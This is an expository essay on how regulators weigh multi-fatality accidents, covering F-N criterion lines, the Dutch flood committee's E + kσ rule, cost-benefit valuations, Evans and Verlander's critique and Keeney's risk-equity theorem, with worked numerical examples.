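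Farmer's nuclear line can also be read as an aversion to low probabilities. Momal writes the value of a risk on that line as p^0.66 × x, where p is the probability and x the size of the loss. This value is about ten times the expected loss at a probability of 1 in 1,000, 100 times at 1 in a million and 1,000 times at 1 in a billion. Risks of equal value then lie on a line with an exponent of about 1.5. Momal concedes the odd consequence that the weight on the remaining risk rises as safety measures make a disaster less likely.

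To test the idea, Momal asked professionals at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, how far the probability of an accident would have to fall for its risk to be halved, or divided by 3, 5 or 10. Excluding those who showed no aversion, the average answers of the 37 respondents imply exponents of about 1.7 to 1.8 for a severe reactor accident and at least 2.5 for one with massive releases. But about half the answers for the severe accident showed no aversion, and the respondents found the questions extremely difficult. Many seem to have applied a formula, such as squaring the number in the question.

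The Delft thesis *The Cost of Risk Aversion* adds measured risk preferences to the calculation behind the Dutch flood standards. This generally lowers the optimal flood probabilities by a factor of about ten, at a cost of €37 per resident per year. Most of the change comes from how people weigh probabilities. A uniform factor of ten would lower a criterion line without making it steeper.

### The flood committee's rule

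The most explicit derivation of an exponent comes from the Dutch Technical Advisory Committee on Water Defences. In a report for the committee, Vrijling (1985), in *Enkele gedachten aangaande een aanvaardbaar risiconiveau in Nederland* ("Some thoughts on an acceptable level of risk in the Netherlands"), used two methods to find an accepted level of risk. One was economic and concentrated on expected damage. The other used accident statistics and concentrated on deaths. As TU Delft presents it, the committee's rule for deaths from one type of activity in the whole country is

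E(N) + kσ(N) ≤ 100β

where E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year and σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the yearly number varies around that average. The committee proposed k = 3. The policy factor β is larger for activities that people choose freely and benefit from. It is 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for exposure to floods and 0.01 for living near a factory or LPG station.

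If an accident has a yearly probability p and always kills N people, the expected number of deaths per year is E = pN and the standard deviation is σ = N√(p(1 − p)). Two accidents with equal expected deaths can have very different standard deviations.

| | Single death | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths (N) | 1 | 100 |
| Probability a year (p) | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Expected deaths a year (E) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
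| Standard deviation (σ) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| E + 3σ | 0.31 | 3.01 |

The disaster uses up about ten times as much of the national limit, almost entirely because of σ.

A regulator who wants to apply the rule to individual plants has to divide the national limit among them. Suppose there are N_A independent sites, each with a probability p of an accident that kills N people. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, add up to about N_A × p × N². The national standard deviation is therefore N√(N_A p). For rare accidents with many deaths, E is small compared with 3σ and can be left out, so the rule becomes

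kN√(N_A p) ≤ 100β

Dividing by kN√N_A and squaring both sides gives

p ≤ C / N², with C = (100β / (k√N_A))²

This is a criterion line with α = 2. With β = 0.03, k = 3 and 1,000 sites, C = (3 / (3 × 31.6))² = 0.001, which gives 10⁻³/N², the Dutch line for chemical installations. Leaving out E makes little difference in the range that Dutch authorities consider. At ten deaths, 1,000 sites exactly on the line have E + 3σ = 3.1, against a limit of 3.

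The rule has a clear advantage over a line that regulators set for each site separately, because it starts from a national total and so makes each site's limit stricter as the number of sites grows. Stallen and colleagues similarly argue that local limits should be consistent with interests beyond the locality.

### Why the match does not justify the square

The exponent is 2 only because the committee chose the standard deviation, which involves squaring the number of deaths, as its measure of spread. Changing β, N_A or k moves the line up or down but does not change its slope, unless k is zero. In that case only expected deaths matter, the limit is 100β / (N_A × N) and α is 1. If the committee had instead used the cube root of the average cubed death toll, α would have been 3. A reason to doubt that an accident's badness grows with the square of its death toll is therefore also a reason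 to doubt that σ is the right measure.

The standard deviation works well for totals that vary fairly evenly around an average, such as yearly road deaths. But the disaster in the table kills nobody in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and 100 people in the remaining one, so no year's death toll differs from the average by anything close to the σ of 1.0.

The match with the industrial line also depends on the choice of β. TU Delft notes that the Dutch limit on individual risk near hazardous installations corresponds to β = 0.01, but the match for societal risk needs 0.03. With β = 0.01 and 1,000 sites, C would be 0.00011, nine times stricter than the actual line. Reproducing the actual line with β = 0.01 would require assuming only 111 sites. The formula leaves enough freedom to produce almost any C, and officials had obtained theirs from the distances and housing numbers in the LPG rule. The derivation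 can fit the Dutch line, but it does not explain why the line should have an exponent of 2.

For floods, the committee's subject, the formula gives a very different limit from the economic method. The Netherlands has about 100 dike rings, areas enclosed by flood defences and high ground. With β = 0.1, each would have a limit of 0.11/N². In 1960 an earlier body, the Delta Committee, compared the cost of dikes with economic damage and calculated an acceptable flood probability for Central Holland of 8 in a million a year, according to Vrijling. At that probability, a flood there would meet the 0.11/N² limit only if it killed no more than about 120 people.

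### Whether past accidents show what people should accept

The limit of 100β is based on accident statistics. According to TU Delft, this assumes that accident rates result from a long process in which society balances safety against other aims, and so show what society finds acceptable. Jongejan summarises this as the belief that "is" equals "ought", and calls it controversial.

People may put up with a risk for reasons that do not make it acceptable. They may not know about it, like the neighbours of the Rijnmond installations while the results of the risk study were secret. They may also lack alternatives, like the poor man in Jongejan's example who drives an old, unsafe car because he has no other way to get to work. Where a majority decides, it can also impose risks on a minority that never agreed to them.

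Defenders can reply that the alternatives are also poor. A full cost-benefit analysis takes time and money, and valuing the social effects of a disaster is extremely difficult. Accident rates at least come from real decisions in which people gave up something for safety. Jongejan considers the rates useful for identifying unusually dangerous activities and starting a debate about them. In *Acceptable risk as a basis for design*, Vrijling, van Hengel and Houben (1998) call the degree of protection a matter of political choice, which leaves politicians free to reject what the statistics imply.

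This is a reasonable defence of using past accidents as a starting point for the level of a limit, but even for that purpose the committee's numbers do not fit the statistics well. Driving has a β of 1, so its national limit is 100. Road traffic kills about 650 people a year in the Netherlands, which is more than six times the limit before any allowance for σ.

The defence does not support the choice of exponent. Jongejan shows how analysts could derive a national line from the existing risks of transporting hazardous materials by road, by placing a line with a slope of −2 so that it just touches the national F-N curve. This gives 1.5/N². The data determine the 1.5, but the slope is an assumption. A line with a slope of −1 could touch the same curve at another point, and the method gives no reason to prefer either slope.

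Stallen and colleagues sort the ways of setting societal risk limits into formal analysis, professional judgment and bootstrapping, which infers acceptable risks from past practice. In these terms, the flood committee's limit of 100β comes from bootstrapping and its use of 3σ is a professional judgment, although its rule looks like formal analysis.

### What an exponent costs

Another way to judge an exponent is to convert it into money. Høj values preventing a single death at 7 million Swiss francs and multiplies this by N^(α−1), the extra weight of each death in an accident that kills N people. The table gives the resulting value per death in millions of francs. The column for α = 1.4, the exponent in HSE's old screening index, uses the same formula.

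| Deaths in the accident | α = 1 | α = 1.4 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 18 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 7 | 44 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 111 | 7,000 | 7,000,000 |

At α = 2, each death in a 1,000-death accident is worth 7 billion francs, and the whole accident 7 trillion. Without the extra weight, the deaths would be worth 7 billion in total. If the extra weight stands for follow-on damage, such an accident would have to cause almost 7 trillion francs of it. Høj compares this with the yearly output of the whole world, which was less than 100 trillion francs. At α = 3, the follow-on damage would be about 7,000 trillion francs, or more than 70 years of world output.

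The calculation also works in reverse. If an accident that kills 1,000 people causes follow-on damage worth D billion francs, the exponent that matches it is

α = 1 + log₁₀(1 + D/7) / 3

Damage of 7 billion francs, which doubles the cost of the accident, gives α = 1.1. Damage of 100 billion gives about 1.4, and a trillion gives 1.7. The arguments about disruption and trust can therefore support a substantial extra weight with an exponent well below 2. How far the exponent should exceed 1 depends on the damage that large accidents cause, which may differ between a chemical explosion and a reactor accident with the same death toll. Høj recommends estimating this damage directly instead of choosing an exponent to represent it.

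The Dutch government has used both approaches. Jongejan points out that its cost-benefit analyses for flood defences valued every death equally, while its industrial line had an exponent of 2. If a single death is worth €1 million, 100 deaths in one accident are worth €100 million by the first method and €10 billion by the second. If the flood analyses also squared death tolls, loss of life could dominate them. Jongejan also mentions dropping the extra weight for industry instead, but doubts that expected deaths alone would capture the anxiety large accidents cause.

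A regulator who enforces a criterion line makes someone pay for safety, even if, as a defender of the square might answer, the line is a limit and was never meant as a price. If each death in the hypothetical depot's 200-death gas cloud counts 200 times, the benefit of eliminating the cloud rises from £1,650 to £330,000. The same £330,000 would prevent 200 times as many expected deaths as eliminating the cloud if it were spent on measures that prevent single deaths at £1.65 million each.

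## The case for counting each death equally

Each person who dies in the hypothetical depot's gas cloud loses no more than a passer-by who dies alone when a hose leaks. With an exponent of 2, a regulator counts each death in the cloud 200 times, so the passer-by's death has half a per cent of the weight of a resident's. Nothing about dying alone seems to justify this lower weight.

Britain's way of valuing safety also supports counting each death equally. As the philosopher Wolff explains in *What is the value of preventing a fatality?*, the official value of preventing a death is the sum of what many people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, not the price of a life. A value of £1 million means the average person would pay about £10 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000. If 100,000 people each pay this, they spend £1 million and prevent one death on average. Each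 person's £10 buys the same extra safety whether the danger is a leaking hose that would kill only them or a cloud that would also kill their neighbours. They may also pay something for their neighbours' safety, but the neighbours are equally worth protecting from accidents that kill one person at a time.

Wolff is less sure about catastrophes. A reactor explosion that happens once in 100,000 years and kills 100,000 people causes one expected death a year, but Wolff doubts that regulators should evaluate it in the same way as a steady stream of single deaths. One reason for caution is that a nuclear accident has effects beyond the loss of life. There is good reason to count those effects, but they do not make each of the 100,000 deaths worse.

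A different objection, made by Hansson (2000) in *Seven Myths of Risk*, is that expected deaths leave out who imposes a risk, whether the people exposed to it consented and who benefits. Risking one's own life to earn a fortune, for example, is different from risking somebody else's life to earn it. These are good reasons to treat two activities differently even if their expected deaths are equal. But none of them depends on how many people a single accident kills, so they do not support an exponent above 1 either.

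### Lives saved for the same money

Suppose a government can afford only one of two safety measures, each costing £1 million a year. Better barriers at level crossings would prevent one single-death accident every two years. A stronger chlorine tank would reduce the frequency of an accident that kills 500 people from once in 5,000 years to once in 10,000.

| | Level crossings | Chlorine tank |
|---|---|---|
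| Deaths per accident | 1 | 500 |
| Accidents prevented a year | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Benefit a year at α = 1 (expected deaths prevented) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Benefit a year at α = 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Benefit a year at α = 2 | 0.5 | 25 |

Over a century, the barriers save about 50 people. The tank has a 1 per cent chance of saving 500 people and otherwise saves nobody, so it saves five on average. Yet an official who uses any exponent above about 1.37 would choose the tank, and on average 45 more people would die each century.

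To save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget, officials have to fund the measures that prevent the most expected deaths per pound. If extra weight for large accidents changes the ranking of these measures, some money goes to a measure that prevents fewer expected deaths than another the same money could have funded. Someone who defends squaring the number of deaths can reply that avoiding a disaster is worth the 45 lives, but then has to explain what society gets in return.

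Britain has faced a similar choice between rail and road. Wolff, in *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, describes equipment that reduces the risk that a train passing a red light will hit another train. It cost about £585 million, or between £5 million and £20 million for each life saved. A more ambitious system under discussion would have cost at least £3.6 billion, or almost £100 million for each passenger's life saved. At the time, train accidents killed about six passengers a year, while about 3,500 people a year died on the roads. Wolff reports indications that the money already spent on rail might have saved about ten times as many lives if it had been spent on road safety.

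The gap is too large to ignore, but not all of it comes from an aversion to large accidents. Train passengers have no control over the train and expect the railway company to keep them safe, whereas many drivers think they can look after themselves.

The argument from lives saved also assumes that someone can move money from one safety measure to another. A transport ministry may be able to move it from rail to road. But if the depot's operator decides not to spend £330,000 on eliminating the gas cloud, the money stays with the company or its customers, who won't spend it on level crossings and may not use it to save lives. Hansson rejects judging safety in every sector by one standard, because railway safety, workplace safety and medical screening are each part of larger decisions that people make in different ways. The argument is therefore strongest where one agency divides its own budget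 between measures against small and large accidents.

Government economists have a further reason to reject extra weight. A team at City University in London had tried to derive multipliers for the costs of large accidents from a utility function, a formula that relates an institution's wealth to its welfare. Spackman (2009), in *Review of the J-value literature*, a report for HSE, objected that such functions describe individuals or households, and only in simple cases. Institutions should normally be risk-neutral. Exceptions include systematic risk, in which losses tend to come when the whole economy is doing badly, and losses that could bankrupt a private firm. Spackman found neither relevant to the government projects the team had considered.

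### Judging a system by its worst point

A regulator could accept all these arguments, choose α = 1 and still use a criterion line. But Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that a criterion line of any slope can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

Their argument starts from the score introduced earlier, the largest ratio of a system's F-N curve to the limit. A regulator who uses the limit to choose between designs picks the one with the lowest score. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule because it minimises a maximum. It uses only the worst point on each curve.

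The depot shows how this goes wrong. Suppose its operator starts loading far more gas, but mainly when the wind is blowing away from the town. Clouds that drift towards the town and kill 200 people become 10 per cent rarer, while those that drift away and kill 20 become ten times as frequent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the Dutch line, 10⁻³/N² | 8 | 7.3 |
| Expected deaths per million years | 736 | 1,056 |
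| Expected value of N² per million years | 9,860 | 15,540 |

The depot's expected deaths have risen by 43 per cent, yet it has improved when judged against the Dutch line. The change is even worse if one squares the death tolls, as anyone who accepts that line's exponent should.

### Two tolerable systems that score 0.55

Evans and Verlander consider the inconsistency more serious. If two systems are each just tolerable, a regulator who assesses them together against the sum of their limits should find the combination just tolerable, because the risks have not changed. Likewise, two intolerable systems should not become tolerable because a regulator assesses them as one.

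Evans and Høj restate the counterexample with two systems. One has an accident that kills 10 people and happens 0.1 times a year, and the other has an accident that kills 100 people and happens 0.01 times a year. Each system has the limit 1/N, so together they have the limit 2/N.

| | System 1 | System 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1/N | 1/N | 2/N |
| F ÷ limit at 10 deaths | 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1 | 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.11 ÷ 0.2 = 0.55 |
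| F ÷ limit at 100 deaths | 0 | 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 | 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5 |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The two systems are each at their limit, but combined they score 0.55, which suggests room for almost twice as much risk. The score falls because the systems reach their limits at different death tolls. Combining them doubles the limit at every death toll, but at 10 deaths the second system adds only a tenth of the first system's frequency, and at 100 deaths the first adds nothing.

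The same arithmetic can make systems that fail separately pass when combined. If both accidents happened 1.5 times as often, each system would score 1.5 and fail, but the combination would score 0.825 and pass. Jongejan mentions airlines as a practical case. Two airlines could change whether their risks are acceptable by exchanging some of their activities, even if no flight became safer.

A limit on expected deaths avoids this problem. Each system in the table has one expected death a year, so together they have two. If the limit is one for each system, the combined limit is also two, so the combination exactly meets it. This always works because expected deaths are a sum over accidents, and combining two systems adds their totals. But the largest ratio on a combined curve equals the sum of the two original scores only in special cases, such as when both curves have the same shape.

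### Redrawing the boundary of a site

Regulators do not usually add limits together. Dutch authorities applied the same line to a small LPG station and a large chemical complex. This created a different problem, because two sites that just pass can fail if they are counted as one. For example, if the two systems in the table belonged to one site with the limit 1/N, F at 10 deaths would be 0.11, above the limit of 0.1.

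An operator could meet the limit by splitting its site among several companies. The depot fails the Dutch line because its 200-death accident is eight times as frequent as the line allows. If eight companies each owned an eighth of the tanks, and an accident at any of them could still kill 200 people, each company would be exactly at the limit, but the town would be in the same danger as before.

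Dutch rules on individual risk originally discouraged companies from splitting up a plant. According to Jongejan, the resulting companies would almost certainly have had a problem with individual risk because they were so near each other, and one of them would have had to close. The 2004 decree on external safety dropped this protection.

If a uniform limit on expected deaths replaced the F-N line, operators could still get around it by splitting their sites, since eight small companies would have eight allowances. A regulator could prevent this by making each company's allowance proportional to its share of the original site. Evans and Verlander's example shows that this fix does not work for F-N lines in general.

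### Why a fixed line does not fit a disutility function

Jongejan adds a more general criticism. Suppose a regulator finds a plant just tolerable if it has an accident that kills 10 people once in 100 years and one that kills 100 people once in 10,000 years. The regulator sets the limit at the plant's own F-N curve, which allows 0.0101 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths. The operator then finds a way to eliminate the 100-death accident.

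The plant originally had 0.11 expected deaths a year. If every death counts equally, it could now have its 10-death accident 0.011 times a year and be no worse than before. If the regulator squares death tolls, that frequency rises to 0.02 a year. But the line still allows only 0.0101 a year, just over half of that, which would be right only if an accident with 100 deaths were no worse than one with 10.

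The appropriate limit at 10 deaths therefore depends on how often larger accidents happen, but a fixed line does not adjust for that. Jongejan concludes that nobody has yet formally linked F-N criteria to expected utility theory, the standard economic theory of choice under uncertainty, and that doing so is unlikely to be easy.

### What remains of the extra weight

Evans and Verlander recommend minimising expected disutility, the sum of each accident's frequency times its badness. Badness can be the number of deaths, N, but it can also be N² or N^1.4.

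In the two-system example, the sums at α = 2 are 0.1 × 10² = 10 for the first system and 0.01 × 100² = 100 for the second. They total 110, so separate limits of 10 and 100 add up to the correct limit for the combined system. The proof therefore shows that the criterion line fails as a decision rule, but it doesn't rule out giving large accidents extra weight. A regulator who favours squaring the number of deaths can set a limit on this sum instead of using the line. HSE's old screening index was already a sum of this kind, with an exponent of about 1.4.

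Counting each death equally still has an advantage, because the result does not depend on what counts as one accident. Jongejan notes that an extreme event could flood several Dutch dike rings. If a storm floods two of them and kills 500 people in each, an analyst can call it one flood with 1,000 deaths or two floods with 500 each. With an exponent of α = 2, the first description gives a badness of 1,000,000 and the second gives a total of 500,000. With equal weights, both give 1,000. Analysts who use an exponent above 1 therefore need a rule for deciding when two disasters are one, and they cannot get it from the death toll. The same problem arose when planners divided a housing estate near a plant into blocks.

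### Lines as guides for scrutiny

Regulators can reply that they do not use the lines as decision rules. The Dutch line was an orientation value that authorities could exceed if they justified it, and Britain's national line marked risks that deserved special study. An inconsistent result does less harm if it leads only to further discussion. Jongejan accepts that F-N criteria can be practical tools for roughly balancing risks against other interests, even without a theoretical foundation.

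This is a fair defence of looking at F-N curves. The depot's curve shows officials that an accident could kill 200 people, which they can't tell from a figure of 0.0007 expected deaths a year. It is a weaker defence of the line, because even a rough guide should send officials to the most dangerous sites first, and a score based on one point can rank sites wrongly, as the change in loading at the depot showed. Calculating expected deaths instead takes only minutes, since an analyst who can draw an F-N curve already has the death toll and frequency of every accident and only has to multiply and add them.

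Høj goes further and does not recommend using the lines to evaluate risk at all. A less drastic solution is to keep the curve to describe the risk, use a sum to rank sites, and leave the decision to officials who can see both.

### Pricing the wider damage

An analyst who counts deaths equally still needs to account for the disruption and lost trust that large accidents cause. The analyst can follow Høj's advice to estimate these effects directly, then add them to the value assigned to the deaths.

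Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984), in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, give the main reason for counting each death equally. They draw on several empirical studies to argue that there is insufficient justification for using any function of the death toll to represent an accident's effect on society. One reason is that people react to an accident as a signal of future trouble, and two accidents with the same death toll can signal very different dangers.

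In 2000, for example, a rail shattered under a high-speed train at Hatfield, north of London, killing four people. Similar faults might have existed elsewhere, so the British railway industry imposed speed restrictions across the network while engineers checked the track. Timetables collapsed and many passengers drove instead. Wolff cites an unsourced estimate that the extra traffic may have killed as many as five people in the first month. At α = 2, four deaths in one accident are as bad as 16 single deaths. But most of the disruption came from the possibility that other rails would break. If the same four people had died because the train hit a lorry, nobody would have needed to inspect the whole network.

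If an accident's badness is measured by any power of its death toll, accidents that kill nobody also score zero. In 1978 a tank car exploded at a Dutch filling station without killing anyone, and shortly afterwards the government began to restrict LPG stations across the country.

The gas cloud at the depot shows how direct pricing works. At HSE's value of £1.65 million per death, 200 deaths are worth £330 million. If evacuation, lost production and inspections at similar depots would cost another £500 million, the total is £830 million. The chance of the accident over 25 years is five in a million, so eliminating that risk is worth £4,150.

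| Method | Value of eliminating the cloud for 25 years |
|---|---|
| Deaths only, each counted once | £1,650 |
| Deaths and £500 million of other damage | £4,150 |
| Deaths only, with α = 2 | £330,000 |

With equal weights, the last figure is justified only if the deaths and other damage together would be worth £66 billion. An economist can check whether an accident at one depot could plausibly do that much harm, but no similar check exists for the choice of an exponent.

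A regulator who prices the wider damage must drop at least the part of the extra weight that was meant to represent it. Otherwise the damage counts twice, once in the estimate and again in the exponent. This could easily happen under ALARP, since British operators already include avoided clean-up costs in their calculations.

Spackman also supports the direct approach. After rejecting the multipliers, the report for HSE suggested looking more closely at all the public spending and other costs that follow from particular hazards. Such costs could sometimes justify spending much more on safety than the expected deaths would.

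Direct pricing is also difficult, because an analyst has to predict how the public and the authorities will react to an accident that has never happened. Some of the damage depends on how people choose to respond. If the speed restrictions after Hatfield did more harm than the faulty rails would have done, it may be cheaper to plan a more measured response than to prevent every crash that might lead to an overreaction.

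Fear is especially hard to price. In a survey of about 1,000 people that Wolff mentions, the average guess for the number of passengers killed in British railway accidents each year was 99, excluding extreme answers, while the actual average was about six. Wolff doubts that information campaigns to correct such errors do much to calm people, and suggests that spending huge sums on almost useless safety devices could turn out to be the cheapest way to reduce anxiety. Even so, a government that wanted to spend money on reassurance would have to find out what frightens people and what would calm them, and it could not learn either from a formula based on the number of deaths.

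### Equal deaths, unequal limits

Limits can differ between sites even if every death is valued equally. Suppose one Dutch plant can prevent 0.01 expected deaths a year for €10,000, while another would have to spend €1 million to prevent the same number. The cost per death prevented is €1 million at the first plant and €100 million at the second, yet a uniform limit could require only the second plant to act.

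Jongejan's cost-benefit critique of Dutch practice centres on the different purposes of individual and societal risk limits. Limits on individual risk protect people from a disproportionate share of danger, so there is a case for applying them equally. Societal limits are meant to balance the harm from accidents against the cost of preventing them, which varies. In Jongejan's view, those who demand uniform societal limits confuse fairness with efficiency. The government had already allowed Schiphol airport to exceed the industrial limit because compliance would have cost too much.

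Dutch flood policy, which gave deaths equal weight, was closer to what Jongejan recommends because safety standards varied between dike rings according to the costs and benefits of protection. The national F-N curve for floods was nevertheless far above those for industrial activities. Jongejan warns against concluding from this that the country should move money from industrial safety to dikes, because that depends on how much risk the next euro would remove in each case, which the curves don't show.

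Estimating that for every plant or road would be expensive, so Jongejan proposes a shortcut for the transport of dangerous goods. The government would set one limit for the whole country and divide it among routes according to the quantity of dangerous goods each carries, adjusted for how hazardous they are. In an invented network of six routes, the busiest carries 36 per cent of the adjusted total, so it receives 36 per cent of the national limit of 1.5/N², or 0.54/N². Jongejan admits that the method lacks scientific rigour and, because it keeps the exponent of 2, it corrects the uniform limits without giving deaths equal weight.

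Cost-benefit analyses can also be inconsistent. Jongejan compared five Dutch studies, on contaminated chicken, smoking, polluted soil, lorry safety and the transport and use of hazardous chemicals. Some counted deaths and others counted years of healthy life. Some converted health into money and others listed it separately. Their discount rates, which reduce the value of future costs and benefits, ranged from 1 to 7 per cent a year. Officials could easily misjudge where a euro would save the most lives if they relied on the published totals, even though none of the studies needed an exponent. For flood defences, Jongejan suggests that analysts could also give politicians the financial balance and the F-N curve for each proposed standard, and let them decide how much a lower chance of a large disaster is worth.

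## The case from fairness for accepting concentrated losses

A regulator who counts each death equally uses an exponent of 1. An argument from fairness supports an exponent below 1, so that one accident with 200 deaths counts for less than 200 accidents with one death each. The argument rests on Keeney's proof, in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), that a regulator who judges accidents only by their death tolls and wants to spread risk evenly over people must prefer a small chance of many deaths to the certain loss of a few if expected deaths are equal.

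### Keeney's theorem with two people

Suppose Ann and Bob face a danger with one expected death. The table shows four forms it could take.

| | Ann's chance of dying | Bob's chance of dying | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named victim: Ann dies for certain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Random victim: a coin decides which of them dies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate tosses: each has their own coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
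| Shared fate: one coin decides whether both die or neither | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The theorem has three premises. The regulator ranks dangers by their expected badness, which depends only on the number of deaths. Each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. And if two dangers have the same expected deaths, the regulator prefers the one that exposes people more equally, a preference Keeney calls risk equity.

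Of the four dangers, only the named victim and the separate tosses involve independent risks. The separate tosses expose Ann and Bob equally, so the regulator must prefer them. Let D(1) be the badness of one death and D(2) the badness of two deaths together. The named victim then scores D(1), while the separate tosses score D(1)/2 + D(2)/4. The separate tosses are less bad only if

D(2) < 2 × D(1)

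which means that two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one. But in that case the shared fate, which scores D(2)/2, is also less bad than losing one person for certain. A regulator who set out to treat Ann and Bob fairly ends up preferring to gamble with both their lives.

The same reasoning works for any pair of independent risks. If Ann dies with probability p and Bob with probability q, the expected badness is

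(p + q) × D(1) + pq × [D(2) − 2 × D(1)]

Suppose two people face independent risks of death, p and q. The chance that both die is pq, which is largest when p and q are equal if their sum is fixed. Equalising the risks therefore makes it more likely that both people die, so a regulator who always prefers to equalise the risks must give the second death less weight than the first.

For the disutility function N^α, the condition becomes 2^α < 2, so α must be below 1. Catastrophe aversion requires an α above 1, so it is inconsistent with the premises. The theorem does not determine how far below 1 α should be. At α = 0.5, the hypothetical depot's 200-death gas cloud would count as about 14 single deaths, and eliminating it for 25 years would be worth £117 instead of £1,650.

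Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in a technical note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, state the conflict for a larger group. They compare two situations in a population of N people. In the first, one person is certain to die, but nobody can yet identify who. In the second, each person faces an independent 1/N risk of death. With 100 people, the probability that the independent risks kill nobody is 37 per cent, that they kill one person 37 per cent, and that they kill two or more 26 per cent. A regulator who squares death tolls finds the independent risks about twice as bad as the certain death, but by Keeney's theorem, a regulator who favours risk equity must prefer the independent risks.

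Yet if a fair lottery picks the single victim, everyone has a 1 in 100 chance of dying from either danger. Equal exposure is then no reason to prefer one danger to the other, so the preference must come from another of Keeney's premises.

### Why fair chances do not settle the exponent

The faulty premise is that only the number of deaths matters. Most people would probably think it fairer to toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob dies than to let Ann die for certain. But exactly one person dies either way, so any function of the death toll scores the two options equally. Keeney's regulator wants to spread risk evenly but therefore cannot prefer the coin toss, even though it is the simplest way to do so.

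Broome (1982), in *Equity in Risk Bearing*, argued that utility functions of this kind are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that Keeney's conclusion about gambling with lives is therefore invalid. Broome later argued that fairness can be part of the outcome, so that dying after a fair lottery is a different outcome from dying without one.

Suppose a regulator squares death tolls and adds 0.6 to the score for the unfairness of singling Ann out. The named victim scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, and the separate tosses score 1/2 + 4/4 = 1.5, so the regulator prefers the separate tosses, as risk equity requires. The regulator is still averse to catastrophes, because the random victim scores 1 and the shared fate scores 2.

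Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, describe a hurricane that may destroy one of two cities, each with 50 inhabitants. The government can protect one city completely, or divide its budget and halve the risk to both. The probability that 50 people die is the same under both options, so the F-N curves are identical. The options differ only in whether one city bears all the risk.

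One can also favour fair chances without taking a view on large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, examine rules that calculate each person's expected wellbeing and give priority to people who have little of it. One such rule adds the square roots of the survival chances. The danger with a named victim scores √0 + √1 = 1, while the other three dangers all score 2 × √0.5 = 1.41. The rule ranks singling Ann out as worst, but is indifferent between one certain death, with each person equally likely to die, and a gamble that could kill both. Fairness in chances is therefore no argument for an exponent above or below 1. Regulators can protect it through their limits on individual risk, whatever the exponent on the criterion line.

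Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined how far different ideas of equity can be reconciled. For a society of two people with a fixed number of expected deaths, Fishburn stated six equity axioms and worked out the largest sets of them that can hold together without contradiction. Fishburn did this first for any utility function that ranks dangers consistently, and then only for those that rank them by expected value, as Keeney's does.

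With one expected death, the probability that both people die equals the probability that neither does. Once this probability is fixed, the only remaining choice is how to divide the chance that exactly one dies between Ann and Bob. An expected-value rule based on death tolls takes account of the probability that both die, but not of this division. In *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, Fishburn and Straffin (1989) continued this work by comparing whole distributions of possible deaths.

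### Equality after the event

Fairness can also concern outcomes. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish equity in the process that leads to deaths (which economists call ex ante) from equity in the deaths themselves (ex post). A lottery to decide whether Ann or Bob dies is fair beforehand, but it leaves one of them dead and the other alive. If they instead both live or both die, they are equal afterwards too.

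Gajdos and colleagues illustrate the choice with a sinking ship that has four passengers and a lifeboat for two. The captain can hold a lottery for the seats, and two passengers will certainly die. If all four board, the lifeboat has a 50 per cent chance of sinking and drowning everyone. Either way, each passenger has a 50 per cent chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is two. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes chooses the lottery, while someone who values a common fate puts everyone in the boat.

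The economist Thomas Schelling gave a practical reason for choosing a common fate. As Rheinberger and Treich recount, he imagined a family of four who must fly and have four aircraft to choose from. One is defective, but nobody knows which. If each takes a different aircraft, one of them dies and three grieve. If they all fly together, there is a three in four chance that nobody dies and a one in four chance that they all die, leaving almost nobody to grieve.

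Fleurbaey (2010) developed a general theory of equality after the event in *Assessing risky social situations*. The paper begins with an objection to rules based only on people's chances beforehand. Suppose climate change will either benefit the high latitudes and harm the low ones, or do the reverse, and either way the final distribution of wellbeing will be much worse than without it. If nobody's expected wellbeing falls, the change is harmless under such a rule, although it is certain to turn out badly.

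Fleurbaey's theorem has three main premises:

- If one option leads to a better outcome than another whatever happens, it is the better option.
- If everyone is certain to end up equally well off, society should follow the expected wellbeing they have in common.
- If there is no risk, an outcome that is better for everyone is better.

These premises imply that society should rank options by the expected value of the "equally distributed equivalent", which is the level of wellbeing that would be as good as the actual, unequal distribution if everybody had it.

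For example, suppose a survivor has a wellbeing of 1 and a dead person 0, and a dislike of inequality is expressed by averaging the square roots of these values and squaring the result. If Ann dies and Bob lives, the average of √0 and √1 is 0.5, and its square is 0.25. This outcome is as good as one in which both have 0.25, although their average wellbeing is 0.5. The random-victim case scores 0.25 whichever of them dies. The shared-fate case has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, so it averages 0.5 and is better.

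Ann and Bob might object that the regulator should not prefer either option, because each of them has a 50 per cent chance under both and is indifferent. Fleurbaey answers that they are indifferent only because they do not know how the coin will land. When the coin picks one victim, the regulator already knows that one of them will die and the other will live, though not which, and can therefore side with the person who will lose. When they share the same fate, the regulator knows no more about the result than they do.

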